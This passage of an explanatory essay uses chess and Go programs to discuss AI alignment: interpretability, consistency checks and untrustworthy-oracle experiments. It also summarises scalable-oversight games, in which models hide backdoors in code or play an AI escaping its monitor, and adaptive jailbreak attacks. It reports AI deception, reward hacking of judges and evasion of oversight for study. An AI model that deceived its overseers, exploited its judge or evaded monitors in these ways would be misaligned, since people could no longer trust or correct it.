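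Sandmann and colleagues then worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the complete network played a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The two interventions had broadly similar effects to those in solved puzzles, and probes could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of cases, Leela's value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose quiet moves instead. Leela's last layers increasingly favoured protecting its king and reducing the opponent's threats.

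To test whether this caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved, so the change did more than restore discarded answers. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the errors, but it comes from one network, and the researchers haven't worked out exactly how that network implements the preference.

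The training goal doesn't cause these errors. Leela's policy learns to imitate its search, and on the forgotten puzzles, the search used in training spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so a habit that is sensible in ordinary games went uncorrected. With enough search, the full program still finds most of these moves.

Tests like these look for one mechanism at a time. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to trace the computation through a whole Leela network. They approximate each part of the network with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They switch off features one at a time to measure which ones affect a move and which affect each other.

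Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation. The new features averaged 4.15 or 3.73, depending on which part of the network they came from, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons. Still, people can describe many of them only roughly. One feature seems to represent checkmate threats by the opponent's queen. That description was right in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the description.

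Lin and colleagues examine one position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers could follow information about the bishop that supports the checkmate and about a black rook that seems to defend against it. They attribute the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence. This fits the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found, but the explanation, though detailed, covers only one position.

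### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world makes some concepts useful to almost any mind that learns about it, so very different minds will settle on the same ones. If this is true, alignment should be easier, because an AI system would probably have concepts close to the ones people use to say what they want.

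AlphaZero provides some support for the hypothesis. It learned recognisable versions of material and king safety without human games, and when McGrath and colleagues trained it a second time, these concepts developed in much the same way. Its move preferences varied more between training runs. In one well-known opening, two of four runs came to strongly favour one reply and the other two favoured another. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because experts consider the replies about equally good.

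KataGo's failure to judge ring-shaped groups looks like a more serious counterexample. Whether a group can be captured is about as natural a concept as Go has. It follows directly from the rules, every beginner learns it, and a program can hardly win without it. Yet KataGo's version of the concept differs from the human one on large rings. If a network can fail to learn even this concept as humans understand it, there is less reason to expect it to learn vaguer ones, such as harm or consent, the way humans do.

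One reply is that KataGo did learn the concept, but only for common cases. In ordinary games, it judges which groups are safe at least as well as strong players do, and large rings of doubtful safety are very rare. People also learn concepts from typical examples and disagree about odd ones. On this view, different minds do converge where they have had enough practice, and the hypothesis was never broader than that.

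This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it much less useful for alignment. The weaker version doesn't imply that an AI system will share people's concepts in situations new to both, which is where people would most need it to. The reply also doesn't explain why extra training on rings didn't fix KataGo's weakness. People manage with far fewer examples, perhaps because they can fall back on the rule and count a group's liberties one by one.

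The AlphaZero results don't settle the matter, because probes tested on human games measure agreement in common cases. A probe for safe groups, tested on ordinary games, would probably do well on KataGo too without revealing the problem with rings. The forgotten puzzles also raise the possibility that part of KataGo's network detects the danger and later layers override it. In that case, KataGo's concept of a safe group would be sounder than its play suggests. Wang and colleagues' comparison of KataGo's activity with and without a ring can't rule this out.

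Chess and Go networks should be among the easier ones to explain, because the rules are exact and a program can check whether a feature means what researchers think it does. Frontier language models lack these advantages. Like Leela, they seem to sometimes discard correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies in which a language model's middle layers contained the right answer and its late layers replaced it. This happened in one study because the prompt included false examples, and in the other because the model tended to agree with the user. It is not yet known whether language models also discard correct solutions in mathematical reasoning.

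## Checking a stronger player, and how far the comparison holds

Few people who rely on a stronger player can trace how its network works, so they have to judge it by its answers. Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks in 2023 for people in this position.

Each check compares positions whose true values must be related by a known rule, and looks for evaluations that break it. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four such rules. Swapping White's and Black's set-ups and whose turn it is gives an equivalent position, so the evaluation should stay the same. Rotating or reflecting the board should also make no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. The evaluation should also hardly change after the program's own recommended move, because the evaluation is supposed to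 reflect good play by both sides.

Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. Suppose it rates a position 0.4 for Black. After Black plays the recommended move, it is White's turn, so the new rating should be close to −0.4. If the new rating is 0.3, it is 0.7 higher than expected, and at least one of the two ratings is badly wrong. In a position from a master-level game, for example, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance dropped to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

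The table shows how often Leela's ratings differed by more than a given amount when it used 400 visits.

| Check | Positions tested | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

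More search reduces failures, but slowly. On the recommended-move check, differences above 0.25 occurred in 11.2% of positions at a single visit, 0.2% at 400 visits and 0.03% at 3,200. Large failures are easier to find when someone looks for them. With Leela at 1,600 visits, random pawnless positions produced differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases. An algorithm that kept altering the positions with the largest differences raised that rate to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

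Passing all four checks is only weak evidence that a program's evaluations are right, because the checks miss errors that the program makes consistently. A program that rated every position as a draw would pass them all. KataGo would probably pass the recommended-move check through most of a cyclic attack, since it keeps estimating a high chance of winning until the ring is almost lost, though this is an inference from its games rather than a test result.

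Developers could also fix the contradictions that a check looks for and leave others in place. Fluri and colleagues saw a hint of this when they asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to forecast events. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But large contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

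### Advice that may be sabotage

Consistency checks can expose an error, but they don't help a weaker player use a stronger one's advice. Using that advice is harder if the stronger player may want the weaker one to lose.

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying oracles with chess programs. Before every move, a player would get advice from a much stronger program. That program would be either friendly or hostile, and the player would know only the probability of each. The player would at first be a program, so that all participants could learn from millions of games. People could take its place later.

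The researchers would mainly measure how likely it must be that an oracle is friendly before the player stops ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. To see whether the advice mattered, they would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then allow the player only to keep that move or switch to a suggested one.

Miller and colleagues point out that a desperate player may follow advice without being able to judge it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and an oracle knows which one but has a 20% chance of being friendly. Someone who follows it blindly wins at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A chess player in a nearly lost position has the same reason to listen, so we would learn little from such positions about handling untrustworthy advice.

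A hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good to a person but fail later, because the player will stop listening if it suggests obvious blunders. The friendly oracle may struggle to be believed, because the best move can look strange and a hostile oracle can offer the same reassurances. Explanations might not help the player much either. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that language models' explanations were not reliably more accurate when they mentioned recognisable chess ideas. Even a random but plausible explanation could make a model less likely to choose the correct move.

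Miller and colleagues ran no experiments. A forum user called Zane organised a small version with human advisers and described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023). The advised player was rated several hundred points below his three advisers. He knew that two of them were lying, but not which two. His opponent was a chess program set to a strength between his and theirs, and the game lasted about two and a half hours.

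The advised player won. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and felt that he played better than he would have alone. But he finished 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the opponent collapsed before the liar could exploit that trust. At one point the liar invented a danger to the player's queen to steer him away from what looked like the best move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved the player from a possible blunder.

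In the second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost. He captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, and his opponent took his queen. He was also short of time, confused by chess notation and unaware that there were two liars. Zane never organised a third game. One win and one loss, with different players and skill gaps, are almost no evidence of how well people can use untrustworthy advice.

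Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, ran a larger experiment with language models. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played against Stockfish, set to an Elo rating of 2200, by discussing four candidate moves and voting on one. In some games, the researchers instructed one copy to mislead the others. They ran 20 games under each set of conditions and recorded the median final advantage in pawns.

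| Players | Median final advantage |
|---|---|
| One copy alone | 0 |
| Four honest copies | +2.0 |
| Four honest copies, warned of a possible liar | +0.5 |
| Three honest copies and a skilled liar | −2.8 |
| The same, with a warning | +1.5 |
| The same, with no warning but a separate detector that expels suspects | +2.6 |

The warning helped a great deal when there was a liar. When there wasn't, it did harm, as warned copies accused honest colleagues and some concluded they must be the liar themselves. The separate detector, a small language model trained on earlier deceptions, avoided this because it removed suspects without telling the others. The experiment is better evidence about deception than Zane's two games, but because the liar was no better at chess than its colleagues, it doesn't show what happens when the deceiver is also the strongest player.

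### Oversight games between language models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied differences in ability directly. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes.
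- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of success is

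p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

They used the fitted lines to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both models are equally able, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. A model 400 points more able than its overseer then has an even chance of winning. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each stage and succeeds 76% of the time. The chance that both stages succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. More stages make each one easier but add chances to fail, and in this example two stages are best.

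For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight with the best number of stages would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. They calculated these figures from the fitted lines, since they only tested single-stage games. The Debate figure is barely above chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

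The trends may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The outlook for oversight therefore depends heavily on the task, and a result from one game, such as chess advice, may not apply to another.

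### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that games leave out the hardest part of alignment. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra accepted that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. But she thought Go was a poor case study because the win-or-loss signal is precise enough to bring out the program's full ability. She preferred tasks such as giving health advice, where there is no formula for a good answer and a model may know more than the people rating it. She is right that Go can't test alignment on such tasks, but her argument doesn't affect the finding that a program trained on exactly the right signal can still fail badly in unusual positions.

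Game programs such as AlphaZero also have no reason to deceive anyone, because self-play doesn't reward them for what a person believes. Researchers interested in deception have therefore had to add it. Miller and colleagues proposed training hostile oracles, Zane had the liars chosen at random, and Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive, which they list as a limitation. None of them puts it this way, but such studies can at best show how well people or models cope with a liar, not whether an AI system would start lying on its own.

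Others have objected that a game is a closed world. Gregory Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, contrasted a chess program with a robot that has to find someone's office in a building it has never seen. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that researchers were struggling to apply such systems outside games. Both articles were about AI's capabilities, and general models have since made much of that scepticism outdated. The difference between games and the open world still matters for safety, because the rules of Go limit an attacker to legal moves, while no one can list everything that might happen to a system in the open world.

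The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more broadly, in slides for the World Bank, that "most tasks aren't like chess." He says that how much people can calculate limits them at chess, whereas the limits in writing are intrinsic to the task and those in medical research come from missing knowledge. If he is right, AI may never outclass people at most work as thoroughly as it does at chess, and supervising it would be easier than the game studies suggest.

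In reply, the Go researchers, Gleave and colleagues, argue that a system in training will learn to exploit any flaw in the AI judge that scores it. Their adversary learned to exploit KataGo in much the same way, with no intent to deceive, because training rewarded whatever worked. A judge that is not robust is therefore an alignment problem, even if no outsider ever attacks the system.

Cotra's post contains an example from outside games. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that would score highly with a second model trained on human ratings. When they trained it too hard for high scores, the summaries became repetitive and even offensive, so they added a penalty for summaries that differed too much from those written by people.

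This example also suggests that games may understate the problem, though Gleave and colleagues don't make this argument. KataGo's misjudgement came to light because it eventually lost under the rules of Go. People can easily recognise bad summaries. But if an AI judge overrated bad medical or legal advice, there might be no clear sign of the mistake.

### Go and jailbreaks

In a July 2024 article that Scientific American reprinted, Gleave also said that if researchers couldn't solve the issue in a domain as simple as Go, there was little near-term prospect of patching jailbreaks in ChatGPT. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give out harmful information its developers trained it to withhold.

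*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports his view that jailbreaks would be hard to eliminate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Many had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, much as KataGo's defences had looked good until someone trained a new adversary.

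But defences have made jailbreaks harder. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added separate filters to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, although a few people still got past them in a public challenge. The defences for Go also made attacks harder without stopping them.

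The prediction has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Although Go is simpler than conversation, it isn't necessarily easier to defend. KataGo must keep playing in whatever position its opponent creates, whereas a chatbot can refuse to answer, and its owner can block a reply, ban a user or quickly update a filter. But a chatbot's attacker can type anything. Go is therefore an uncertain guide to how quickly defences against jailbreaks will improve.

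### Games and AI mathematics

General models now prove open mathematical conjectures, so researchers no longer depend on games for superhuman systems to study. In *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), Retraction Watch reports that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language.

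A machine-checked proof resembles the result of a game, because people can confirm it without understanding how the system found it. It is better in one respect, because it settles the statement it proves, while winning a chess game doesn't show that every move was good. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

Without a formal proof, readers have to find the mistakes themselves. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them. Much of the work people want from AI is more like an unchecked proof than a checked one, and often nobody could write a formal version of it.

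Games still have practical advantages for studying how to supervise such work. Researchers can freely examine and alter KataGo and Leela, but outsiders cannot do this with the strongest general models. Researchers can also use a chess engine to grade a supervisor's decisions afterwards, as Le Mercier and colleagues did with Stockfish. Mathematics could now provide a similar test with general models. Researchers could ask a weaker judge whether an informal proof is correct, then use Lean to check the judge's answer.
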